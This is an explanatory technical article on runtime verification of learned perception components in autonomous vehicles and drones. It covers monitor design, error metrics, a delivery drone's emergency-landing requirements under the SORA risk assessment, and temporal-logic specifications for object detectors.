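# Runtime verification of learned components in autonomous vehicles and drones

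## What is runtime verification, and what changes when the component is learned?

Runtime verification checks a computer system against stated requirements while the system runs. The name dates from a 2001 workshop. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu did some of the early work at NASA's Ames Research Center, on software for spacecraft, rovers and aircraft. Engineers now apply the method to cars and drones that use a neural network to interpret camera images. Such a network is a learned component because its behaviour comes from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote. The method was easier to apply before learned components, and an example without one shows what it normally relies on.

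### A conventional monitor

Suppose a drone must never fly higher than 120 metres above the ground. This requirement is a property, meaning a statement precise enough for a program to decide whether an observed run meets it. The flight computer stores the time and the altimeter reading ten times a second, and this growing record is the trace. A monitor is a program that reads the trace and returns a verdict. If the verdict is bad, the drone carries out a fallback, such as descending to 100 metres.

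*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) divides the work into three steps. Engineers first write the property unambiguously, then design the monitor, and then instrument the system by inserting observation points that supply the trace without disturbing the system much. These steps are not hard for the altitude limit, because the property is one inequality, the monitor is one comparison, and the altimeter is already on board. Requirements about order and timing need a richer notation, usually a temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

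A monitor has to give its verdict while the flight is still going on, so *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines three verdicts over all possible continuations of the trace. The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation meets the property, "violated" if every continuation breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. Once the altimeter has read 121 metres, the verdict is "violated" and stays that way, because nothing the drone does later can undo the violation. At 90 metres the verdict is "unknown", since the drone may still climb. A monitor for this kind of limit can therefore never return "satisfied" in mid-flight, and its first conclusive verdict comes after the drone has already broken the limit. A designer who wants time for the fallback has to set the monitor's threshold lower, for example at 110 metres.

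### How it differs from testing and proof

In testing, an engineer chooses inputs, runs the system on them and compares the results with the requirement. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) excludes constructing test sequences from runtime verification, in which a monitor checks whatever run occurs. According to AIT's *Runtime Monitoring*, monitors therefore do not address coverage (how much of the system's possible behaviour has been exercised), so engineers often combine them with generated tests.

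Proof before deployment covers every run of a mathematical model of the system. Leucker, a computer scientist who works on runtime verification, points out that a program can pass such a verification and still behave incorrectly in use, because the compiler may contain a bug or the real environment may differ from the one the model assumed. A monitor checks the real system as it runs, though it covers only that single run.

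Testing and proof are both weaker for neural networks. Test engineers measure how thoroughly their tests exercise a program, for instance by counting the branches it takes. Rueß (2022) explains in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* why such measures do not work for neural networks. Neuron coverage is worthless because a single test case is enough to reach all of it, while branch coverage can require exponentially more test cases as the number of neurons grows. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) write in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that developers lack methods for testing a network's sensitivity to changes in the data, so they often miss these weaknesses during development.

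Learned perception is hard to prove safe. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), verification tools can handle networks of modest size, but perception networks have millions or billions of parameters, and realistic sensors are also hard to model. Proving the rest of the vehicle safe does not solve this problem. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that provably keeps the vehicle safe as long as perception is perfect. That guarantee no longer holds when the controller relies on a learned perception module. In fog, for example, the network may misplace the lane markings, and the controller will then follow the misplaced lane.

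Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) state in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that monitors complement rigorous offline testing but cannot replace it.

### What a neural network takes away

Rueß also writes that runtime verification, unlike testing and proof, needs no adaptation to learned components. This is right about recording outputs, since a program can record a network's as easily as an altimeter's, but too optimistic about checking them. The altitude monitor could compare a measured height with a written limit, while a monitor for a pedestrian detector starts without a written limit or a measurement to compare with it.

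In object detection, a network draws a box around each object in an image and names its category. In semantic segmentation, it labels every pixel with a category such as road or tree. Developers score both kinds of output by intersection-over-union, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their intersection-over-union is one third.

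**The missing specification.** *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) compares two machines. The first is a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its engineers can express this as a rule that the distance to any obstacle the laser senses must exceed the braking distance. The second is a car whose emergency braking system should stop for pedestrians but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser does not distinguish the two, and a car that stops for every sensed object is hardly usable. The camera image contains the difference, but the engineers trained a network because nobody can write down which pixel values make a pedestrian.

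Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers should state the requirement as a condition on the network's input, internal values or output. This is an improvement, but *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four errors a pedestrian detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that is not there, assigning the wrong category, or getting the size wrong. Developers can count all four before deployment because people have labelled the images. On the road there are no labels to show whether a pedestrian is actually there, so a monitor cannot detect any of these errors directly.

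The monitor must rely on indirect evidence, and Cheng and colleagues name four sources of it. A monitor can compare the output with that of another sensor, use domain knowledge such as Newton's laws to reject impossible results, compare results over time, or examine how the network reached its decision. Only the last check is specific to neural networks. Each check catches some errors and misses others. For example, a monitor that looks for objects flickering in and out of successive images will flag a pedestrian whom the network loses for a moment, but not one whom it never detected.

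Indirect evidence can also take time to build up while the vehicle keeps moving. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception module that processes ten images a second. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 1.4 metres between images, so if a monitor needs five images to flag a possible fault, the car travels about 7 metres before braking begins.

**Confidence that means little.** An obvious shortcut is to let the network grade itself. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score $x_i$ for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

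$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It gives the same three numbers for scores of −8, −9 and −10, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Developers often read the largest number as the network's confidence in its answer, but the numbers always sum to 1 over the network's categories, which usually don't include "none of these".

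Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, for which every possible answer is wrong. The classifier assigned about 4,000 of them a confidence between 0.95 and 1. The images were small and simple, so the 40 per cent rate should not be assumed to hold for a street camera, but the experiment shows that softmax confidence cannot be read as the probability of being right.

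Learned components can also make errors on ordinary inputs. Ferreira and colleagues cite an average intersection-over-union of 84.5 per cent as the best result they found on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes for semantic segmentation, where the test images are of the same kind as the training images.

### Where a monitor can read, and when a second sensor helps

A network turns an image into an output through a series of layers, and a monitor can read the data before the first layer, between layers, or after the last one.

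An input monitor checks each image before the network processes it. Ferreira and colleagues find that this works well for sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poorly for subtler problems such as an object of an unknown category. Input monitors do not depend on the network, so a separate team can build them. However, two networks trained on the same data can fail on different images, and a monitor that ignores the network cannot be used to predict which images a particular network will fail on. Ferreira and colleagues recommend input monitoring where engineers have clearly defined the operating conditions and the network is reliable within them.

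Inside the network, the monitor reads activations, the numbers that neurons pass from layer to layer. A simple version records the range of each activation during training and raises an alarm when a new image produces a value outside that range. Activations are specific to this network and carry more detail than its final answer. But there are many of them, so monitoring them takes computing time, and Ferreira and colleagues report that there is no settled guidance on which layer to read.

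A monitor at the output checks the result the vehicle will act on. Such monitors need little computation and no access to the network's internals, but they rely on the network's confidence, which can be misleading. Ferreira and colleagues note that softmax-based methods are reasonably good at flagging unfamiliar images but worse at flagging the network's mistakes.

Schotschneider and colleagues surveyed sixteen published methods and rated internal monitoring highest against all three dangers they considered: errors on familiar inputs, errors on unfamiliar inputs, and deliberate attacks. This is weak evidence that internal monitors work better, because different researchers tested the methods on different networks and datasets. Published results in this field also need some discounting. In another survey, Ferreira and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which several methods did poorly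 after good results in their original papers. Both groups expect more from combining monitors than from using any single one.

The methods are confusing partly because they come from separate research communities, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes, and these communities do not all try to detect the same thing. Some monitors check whether the vehicle is within its operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions its designers specified. Others check whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Still others check whether an input is out-of-model-scope (OMS), meaning that this particular network gets it wrong.

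A second sensor provides evidence about the world that did not pass through the network or its camera, which none of the three reading points can do. This evidence is useful when the network's answer implies something about geometry. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Zhou and colleagues that checks a segmentation against lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the network labels a patch as road and the lidar detects an upright surface there, one of them is wrong. Lidar is little use when the question is purely one of category. It can establish that something of human height stands at the kerb, but not whether it is a pedestrian or a statue.

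A second sensor can substitute for the missing ground truth only to the extent that it measures the relevant quantity and fails for different reasons than the first. Ramanagopal and colleagues, also in that survey, used a second camera and treated disagreement between the detections in the two images as a sign that the network had missed an object. This check cannot catch a pedestrian that the network misses in both images.

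### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor for a learned component is therefore also fallible, and developers need to measure how often it is wrong. They do this on labelled images, where they know the correct answers. In a made-up example, the network is wrong on 20 of 100 images and right on the other 80.

| | Network wrong | Network right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | 16 true alarms | 8 false alarms | 24 |
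| Monitor accepts | 4 misses | 72 correct acceptances | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 16 of 24, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of the network's errors that the monitor catches, 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the monitor rejects, 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. These definitions follow Ferreira and colleagues, who count rejecting a bad input as a success. They also warn about accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Accuracy is 88 per cent here, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still be 80 per cent accurate.

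A monitor's precision depends heavily on how often the network errs, so a monitor that does well on a balanced test set can be useless on a good network. Suppose the network errs on 2 images in 100 and the monitor keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate. Among 1,000 images there are now 20 errors, of which the monitor catches 16, and 980 good outputs, of which it rejects 98. Only 14 per cent of its alarms are correct. At ten images a second, it raises about one false alarm every second, which is more often than a car can brake.

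Developers also have to define "wrong" before they can fill in the table. The definition is simple for a single category label. A segmentation is never perfect, so they have to choose a threshold, such as an intersection-over-union below 0.5, and changing it moves images from one column to the other. The table counts every wrong image equally, although the consequences differ enormously. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a network that misses a pedestrian crossing the road with one that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the vehicle's behaviour.

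## What must hold when a drone makes an emergency landing?

A developer can decide which of a network's errors matter only after working out what each error would cause. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) does this for a delivery drone that uses its camera to find a landing place when something fails. It starts from the ways the drone could hurt people and derives requirements for the landing system, including a runtime monitor.

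### The drone and its hazards

In the MEDIDELIVERY case, a drone with rotors carries emergency equipment, such as a defibrillator, across a city. It is about one metre wide, weighs up to 7 kilograms and flies at about 120 metres, above populated areas and beyond its pilot's sight.

If the drone fell from that height without air resistance, it would reach the ground at

$$v = \sqrt{2gh} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.81 \times 120} \approx 48.5 \text{ m/s}$$

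and its kinetic energy would be $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 7 \times 48.5^2$, or about 8.2 kilojoules. This agrees with the paper's figure of 8.23. The fall would take about five seconds.

Guerin and colleagues rate what could happen on the ground from 1 (no effect) to 5 (several deaths).

| Outcome | Severity | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The drone causes an accident involving vehicles on the ground | 5 | Several deaths |
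| The drone injures people on the ground | 4 | One death |
| A fire after the crash threatens wildlife and the environment | 3 | Important injury, or damage to critical infrastructure or the environment |
| The drone hits a building, bridge or power line | 3 | As above |
| The drone crashes into a parked vehicle | 2 | Slight injury, or damage to the drone |

These ratings are judgements about consequences and don't include probabilities, but they are enough to rank a segmentation network's mistakes. Labelling a road as grass could lead the drone to the worst outcome in the table, while labelling grass as road only rules out a possible landing site.

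The drone has four emergency manoeuvres, and the choice depends on what still works:

1. It hovers if an external service drops out temporarily.
2. It returns to base if communication fails permanently, or if an on-board failure leaves it able to navigate.
3. It makes an emergency landing if it can no longer navigate, usually because it has lost its position and its communication link, but can still control its trajectory.
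4. It terminates the flight if it can neither continue nor land safely. It then stops its engines and opens a parachute.

Emergency landing therefore covers a fairly narrow set of failures, in which the drone flies normally but can't determine its position. A stored map of safe sites is of limited use without that position, so the camera is very important.

### Why a parachute is not enough

A parachute makes the drone much less dangerous to a pedestrian it hits. Descending at 5 metres per second in still air, the drone would land with about 88 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 1 per cent of the energy of the free fall. Guerin and colleagues lower the severity rating for hitting a person from 4 to 2 if the drone has an effective parachute.

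Guerin and colleagues leave the severity of a road accident at 5, concluding that a landing on a busy road can always kill several people, whether the drone crashes, lands under control or descends by parachute. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour carries about 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy, nearly 18 times as much as the falling drone, and a driver who swerves to avoid even a gently landing drone can hit another car. Guerin and colleagues therefore require the landing system to avoid roads above all else, and to avoid populated areas unless the drone has an effective way to reduce the impact.

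A parachute also makes roads harder to avoid, because the wind carries the drone sideways during the descent. A formula in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on drone operations, gives the horizontal distance to allow for:

$$S = V_0\, t_P + V_{\text{wind}}\, \frac{H}{V_z}$$

Here $V_0$ is the drone's forward speed, $t_P$ the time the parachute takes to open, $V_{\text{wind}}$ the highest wind speed in which the operator may fly, $H$ the height and $V_z$ the descent rate. With a forward speed of 10 metres per second, an opening time of one second, and 5 metres per second for both the wind and the descent, a drone at 120 metres could come down 130 metres away. EASA's formula for a fall without a parachute gives about 50 metres.

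### What SORA made of this drone

In Europe, a flight like this needs an authorisation, and the operator usually applies for it with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS) writes the procedure, and EASA adapts it for the European Union. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

The operator first finds the drone's ground risk class, a number that rises with the danger to people below. Measures that reduce this danger, called mitigations, lower the number. An air risk class, from a to d, describes how likely the drone is to meet a manned aircraft. The two classes determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), and a higher SAIL requires more evidence that the operation will stay under control.

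Guerin and colleagues used SORA 2.0 to place MEDIDELIVERY in ground risk class 6 and air risk class c. *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (Habibi, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the tables of that version, which confirm the ground risk class. A one-metre drone stays in the lowest column of the ground risk table only if its impact energy is below 700 joules. MEDIDELIVERY has an impact energy of 8.2 kilojoules, so it moves up a column, where a flight beyond the pilot's sight over a populated area is in class 6.

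SORA 2.0 offered three kinds of mitigation, and Guerin and colleagues found that none of them lowered this number:

- M1 reduces the number of people at risk, mainly by planning flights over thinly populated ground. A delivery route through a city cannot avoid every busy road and crowd.
- M2 reduces the effect of an impact, for example with a parachute. It leaves the road accident as it was.
- M3 is an emergency response plan for the time after control is lost. An accident on a busy road happens almost at once, so a plan comes too late to protect the people there.

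The drone therefore came out at SAIL V, or at SAIL VI if the operator had no adequate response plan. The scale runs from I to VI in EASA's text, and the version 2.0 table in Habibi and colleagues also stops at VI. Guerin and colleagues mistakenly describe it as running from 1 to 7, perhaps because the final ground risk class does go up to 7. The correction strengthens their argument, since it makes SAIL V the second-highest level rather than the third-highest. Under EASA's current rules, a drone for SAIL V or VI needs a type certificate, while one for SAIL IV needs only a design verification report from EASA.

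### The proposed requirements

Guerin and colleagues propose a new kind of mitigation, "active-M1", for landing systems that choose a site from live data. Like M1, it reduces the number of people at risk, but the drone does this during the emergency. SORA grades each mitigation by its integrity (how much it reduces the risk) and its assurance (how certain that reduction is), and the proposal sets criteria for both.

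| Level | Integrity | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Landing zones contain no high-risk areas, and the method works under the conditions of the operation, such as the specific city, flight altitude, time of day and season | The applicant declares that the system reaches the integrity level |
| Medium | The choice of zone also allows for improbable single faults, wind, delays, and the drone's behaviour and performance in the manoeuvre | The applicant supplies tests on public datasets and in the place of operation, using video that the authority has verified, and monitors any function that relies on machine learning or complex computer vision |
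| High | Same as medium | A competent third party validates the claim, and extensive tests cover a wide range of light and weather |

Parachute drift shows the difference between low and medium integrity. At the low level, the distance from a road must cover typical drift in normal conditions. With a wind of 3 metres per second, the lowest that EASA accepts for the calculation, the drone from the earlier example drifts 82 metres. At the medium level, the system must also allow for bad weather and faults. In the stronger wind considered earlier, the drone drifts 130 metres, and a parachute that opens one second late adds another 10.

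Guerin and colleagues suggest doing the tests in the place of operation by flying a small drone with the same camera over the area beforehand. They add runtime monitoring because the usual checks during design are not enough for a model without a rigorous specification. Under SORA, the lower of the two grades counts, so a team with an excellent landing system but no monitor would get credit only at the low level.

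The criteria set no limit on how often the landing system may fail. Under SORA's rule of thumb, lowering the ground risk class by one point corresponds to cutting the risk by about 90 per cent. That reduction would be hard to achieve with emergency landing, because the system can help only while the drone still controls its trajectory. If a fifth of dangerous failures left the drone without that control, even a landing system that never failed would remove only 80 per cent of the risk.

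### Is a landing system an emergency response plan?

In *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation*, Loera Ponce, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues (2024) also segment camera images to find a safe site, but they classify autonomous landing differently, writing that it can count as an M3 measure, depending on national law. They reason that an emergency response plan covers situations in which the operator has lost control and people are in immediate danger.

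EASA's current text rules this reading out. It limits the emergency response plan to handling the secondary effects of a loss of control, for example by getting the emergency services to the site, and states that the plan "does not deal with the control of the UA" (unmanned aircraft). Guerin and colleagues chose the better category, because a landing system changes where the drone comes down.

The two papers also rate dangers differently. Loera Ponce and colleagues give each segmentation category a risk level, with grass at 0, vegetation and paved areas at 1, and roofs at 2. The paved category appears to include roads, so an empty stretch of a busy road would be rated a fairly good place to land. The 2021 hazard analysis rates it the worst place in the city. Their training images were also taken from heights of 5 to 30 metres, so a drone at 120 metres would need further tests before it met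 even the low integrity criterion.

### The version in force in late 2026

JARUS released version 2.5 of its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) in May 2024, and EASA published the European edition in September 2025. EASA's adopting decision (2025) also kept the version 2.0 material in force. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) lets each member state decide how long to accept applications under 2.0 but recommends six months. Norway set its deadline at 31 March 2026, according to its Civil Aviation Authority's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Finland was still accepting both versions in January 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026). The United Kingdom's own edition took effect in April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025).

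An operator in the European Union who applies in late 2026 should therefore expect to use version 2.5, although some authorities may still accept 2.0. Version 2.5 changed the mitigations considerably. The table shows how many points each mitigation adds to or subtracts from the ground risk class, with the 2.0 values from Habibi and colleagues and the 2.5 values from EASA.

| Measure | SORA 2.0 | SORA 2.5 |
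|---|---|---|
| Fewer people at risk through planning | M1: −1 to −4 | M1(A), people sheltered by buildings: −1 or −2; M1(B), restrictions on time and place: −1 or −2 |
| Watching the ground during the flight | Not listed | M1(C): −1 |
| Softer impact | M2: 0 to −2 | M2: −1 or −2 |
| Emergency response plan | M3: +1 to −1 | No longer listed |
| Landing site chosen on board | Not listed | Not listed |

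Version 2.5 thus has no standard credit for a landing site that the drone chooses itself. The closest is M1(C), which gives credit to operators who watch the ground and steer away from people during the flight. It allows cameras on the drone as long as they detect people reliably. However, it assumes a remote pilot who adjusts the flight path, it covers people rather than roads, and it is worth one point at most. An operator with a landing system can still ask for credit, because EASA lets national authorities accept additional mitigations and decide how much they are worth.

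MEDIDELIVERY may no longer need the credit under version 2.5, which sets the ground risk class from the drone's size, its maximum speed and the population density. A one-metre drone that flies no faster than 25 metres per second is again in class 6 over a dense city. But its operator can now claim a point for sheltering, because the drone weighs less than 25 kilograms and most people in a city are indoors. That lowers the ground class to 5, which gives SAIL IV with air risk class c. Further points would not lower the SAIL, since the table gives IV for every lower ground class in that column. A drone with a higher maximum speed would start at 7 and reach 6 after sheltering, which means SAIL V. With one more point, that drone would need a verification report instead of a type certificate.

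The sheltering credit does not address road accidents. SORA's ground risk class measures the risk that the drone hits someone, but the worst outcome in the 2021 analysis is that the drone causes a traffic accident. An operator could therefore reach SAIL IV without any system for avoiding roads. Anyone who accepts the 2021 severity ratings has a reason to require such a system, whether or not it earns credit under SORA.

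### From requirements to pixels, metres and seconds

A program cannot tell from one image whether a road is busy or a car is parked, so "avoid busy roads" is not a property it can check. Guerin and colleagues therefore treat every road and every car as forbidden. This rules out some harmless landing sites, but a program can check the resulting condition from the labels of an image.

The next step is to convert the safe distance into pixels. Suppose the camera looks straight down from 120 metres at flat ground, and its square image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 200 metres from side to side. Each pixel covers 5 centimetres, so the drift of 130 metres is 2,600 pixels. But the image extends only 2,000 pixels from its centre to each edge. It doesn't show all the ground the drone might drift to, so no site in it can pass the check.

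The drone could descend to 40 metres and hover before opening the parachute. It would then drift 40 metres in the same wind. It also needs a margin for straying from the chosen point while it checks the image and descends, especially as it has lost its position. If the check takes 4 seconds, the descent takes 20 seconds and the drone strays by half a metre per second, this adds 12 metres, for a total of 52 metres or 1,040 pixels. The drone has to check the image before it descends, because from 40 metres the same camera sees only about 33 metres to each side.

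With these made-up numbers, the requirements become statements that a program can check:

| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Pixels | No pixel within 1,040 pixels of the chosen point has the label "road" or "car" |
| Distance | The safe distance is at least the drift in the highest permitted wind plus the distance the drone may stray |
| Time | The parachute opens no more than 24 seconds after the camera took the image; otherwise the drone starts again with a new image |
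| Conditions | Height, light and season are within the ranges that the tests covered |
| Last resort | If no site has passed by the time the battery reaches its reserve, the drone terminates the flight |

The time limit explains why the system should look for roads and rely on the parachute to protect people. In this example, the drone lands about half a minute after it takes the image, including 8 seconds under the parachute. By then a pedestrian could have walked 40 metres, but the roads will still be in the same place. The last row shows that false alarms are also a risk, because a monitor that rejects every site eventually forces the drone to open its parachute over ground that nobody has checked.

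The distance and time statements depend on quantities the drone can measure or on limits its operator has set. The pixel statement is harder to rely on because it is about labels that the network assigns. If the network labels a road as grass, the statement is still true and the drone lands on the road.

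## How can a requirement on a network's output be written so that a program can check it?

The drone's landing rule applies to a single image, but many requirements on perception also concern time. For example, a detector should not lose a pedestrian for half a second or relabel a cyclist as a car from one image to the next. Engineers write such requirements in a temporal logic.

### Signal temporal logic

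Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic described signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. It applies to numbers that change over time, such as a car's speed or a detector's confidence. Its basic statement is a predicate, which compares a signal with a constant. "The confidence $p$ is at least 0.5" becomes $p_t - 0.5 \ge 0$. Engineers combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators over a window from $a$ to $b$, counted from the current moment:

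- $\square_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds throughout the window.
- $\lozenge_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds at least once in the window.
- $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds at some moment in the window and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before it.

A true-or-false verdict does not show how close a trace came to a violation. Engineers therefore also compute a robustness value, a measure that goes back to Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas (2009). It is negative if the trace violates the property:

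$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(h \ge 0,\,t) &= h(x_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\}\\
\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\,t) &= \max\{\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\}\\
\rho(\square_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\lozenge_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big\{\rho(\psi,t'),\,\min_{t\le t''<t'}\rho(\varphi,t'')\Big\}
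\end{aligned}$$

The robustness of a predicate is its margin. "And" ($\wedge$) takes the smaller of two margins and "or" ($\vee$) takes the larger. In the same way, "always" takes the smallest margin over the window and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in four successive video frames while the car begins to brake. The numbers are made up, and braking is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

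| Frame | Confidence | Margin above 0.5 | Braking | Margin above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the confidence must always be at least 0.5, the robustness value is the smallest confidence margin, −0.09. The trace violates the property at frame 3. If the confidence only has to reach 0.5 eventually, the value is the largest margin, 0.32.

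Now suppose the confidence must stay at or above 0.5 only until the car brakes with at least 60 per cent of full force. The formula gives a value for each frame, treating that frame as the moment when the confidence requirement ends. Frames 1 and 2 give −0.6 and −0.3, because the car isn't braking hard enough yet. Frame 3 gives 0.24, the smallest of its braking margin and the confidence margins of frames 1 and 2. Frame 4 gives −0.09, because the confidence was too low in frame 3. The largest of the four values is 0.24, so the trace satisfies this property, because the confidence dropped only when the car was already braking hard enough.

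The robustness of "always" depends only on the worst frame. Four frames at 0.41 would also give −0.09, although losing a pedestrian for four frames is worse than losing one for a single frame. An engineer who can tolerate one bad frame can nest the operators and require that, for every frame, the confidence reaches 0.5 in that frame or the next. The trace above then scores 0.24, while four frames at 0.41 still score −0.09. The engineer also has to scale signals with different units before computing robustness. If the braking signal were a speed in kilometres per hour, the minimum would otherwise compare kilometres per hour with points of confidence.

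### Objects that appear, vanish and change identity

The example assumed one pedestrian with one confidence signal. A real detector returns a list of objects for each frame, and the length of the list changes. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) explains that STL can handle a fixed number of objects if each gets its own signals, but not an arbitrary number. STL also cannot compare objects in different frames.

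Such comparisons can be important. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Several sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the vehicle could not predict her path.

Dokhanchi and colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 for requirements of this kind. It has quantifiers for "every object in this frame" ($\forall$) and "there is an object in this frame" ($\exists$). It relies on a tracker, a program that gives each object an identity number meant to stay the same from frame to frame. A formula can refer to an object's class (its category), $C(id)$, and to the detector's confidence in that class, $P(id)$. It can also store the current frame in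 a variable, so that a later part of the formula can measure the time since that frame or look up the object's class in it.

Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced, adds operations on regions. It treats a bounding box as a set of points, so a formula can intersect two boxes, unite them, measure their area or test whether they share any point. For example, an engineer can require that an object's boxes in four successive frames share at least one point. If they don't, the object is moving too fast for the camera's frame rate, or the tracker has confused two objects.

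Here is one of their requirements in English: a newly detected object gets a class within one second and then keeps it until it disappears. Hekmatnejad and colleagues translate it as

$$\square\,\forall id_1@x.\,\Big(\big(C(id_1)=0 \Rightarrow \psi_1\big)\wedge\big(C(id_1)>0 \Rightarrow \psi_2\big)\Big)$$

with the two parts

$$\psi_1 = \lozenge\Big((\tau-x\le 1\,\wedge\,\mathcal{F}-x\ge 1)\wedge\square\,\exists id_2.\,\big(id_1=id_2\wedge C(id_2)>0\big)\Big)$$

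$$\psi_2 = \square\,\forall id_3.\,\Big(\big(\mathcal{F}-x\ge 1\wedge id_3=id_1\big)\Rightarrow C(id_1)=C(id_3)\Big)$$

The opening $\square\,\forall id_1@x$ goes through every object in every frame and stores the frame as $x$. The expression $\tau-x$ is the number of seconds since that frame, and $\mathcal{F}-x$ is the number of frames since then. If the object has no class yet (class 0), $\psi_1$ requires a later frame, at most one second away, from which the object always has a class. If the object already has a class, $\psi_2$ compares that class with the object's class in every later frame.

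Hekmatnejad and colleagues check the formula on six frames from KITTI, a set of recorded drives, using the output of the SqueezeDet detector. SqueezeDet labels object 2 a cyclist in frame 1 and a pedestrian in frame 2, 0.04 seconds later, so the trace violates $\psi_2$. The published coordinates of the two boxes give an intersection-over-union of 0.76, so the boxes almost certainly surround the same person.

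The formula $\psi_1$ is stricter than the English sentence it translates, because it requires the object to be present, with a class, in every later frame. An object that starts without a class and then disappears therefore violates the formula, although the English sentence allows this. Replacing the inner condition with $\forall id_2.\,(id_1=id_2\Rightarrow C(id_2)>0)$ fixes this, because the new condition applies only to frames in which the object appears. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, so engineers should test a formula on short traces whose correct verdicts they already know.

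The formula also depends on the identity numbers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned them by hand for this example and note that some don't stay with the same object. Object 3 is a pedestrian whose box starts at pixel 522 in frame 0 and at pixel 877 in frame 1. These must be two different people, but the swap doesn't break the class rule because both are pedestrians. It does break a spatial rule from Balakrishnan and colleagues, which requires at least 30 per cent of an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame. Here the overlap is zero.

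### Relations between road users

Traffic rules often depend on relations such as "in the same lane", which are awkward to express with boxes in an image. In *The SGSM framework*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) describe a significant gap in assurance between the terms used in driving rules, such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian", and the images and point clouds that sensors produce. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) addresses this gap with scene graphs, whose nodes are objects such as cars and lanes and whose edges are relations between them. Two cars are in the same lane if each has an "is in" edge to the same lane node. *Scene Flow Specifications* extends the approach to richer requirements about time.

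Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, draw a rule as a graph so that people who don't know a formal language can discuss it. In one example, a car must pass a stationary obstacle by using the oncoming lane. They divide the manoeuvre into five phases and draw each as a small graph with distances attached. While changing lanes, the car must stay at least 30 metres from the oncoming vehicle and 5 metres from the obstacle. While passing, it must stay at least 30 metres from the oncoming vehicle and 2 metres from the obstacle.

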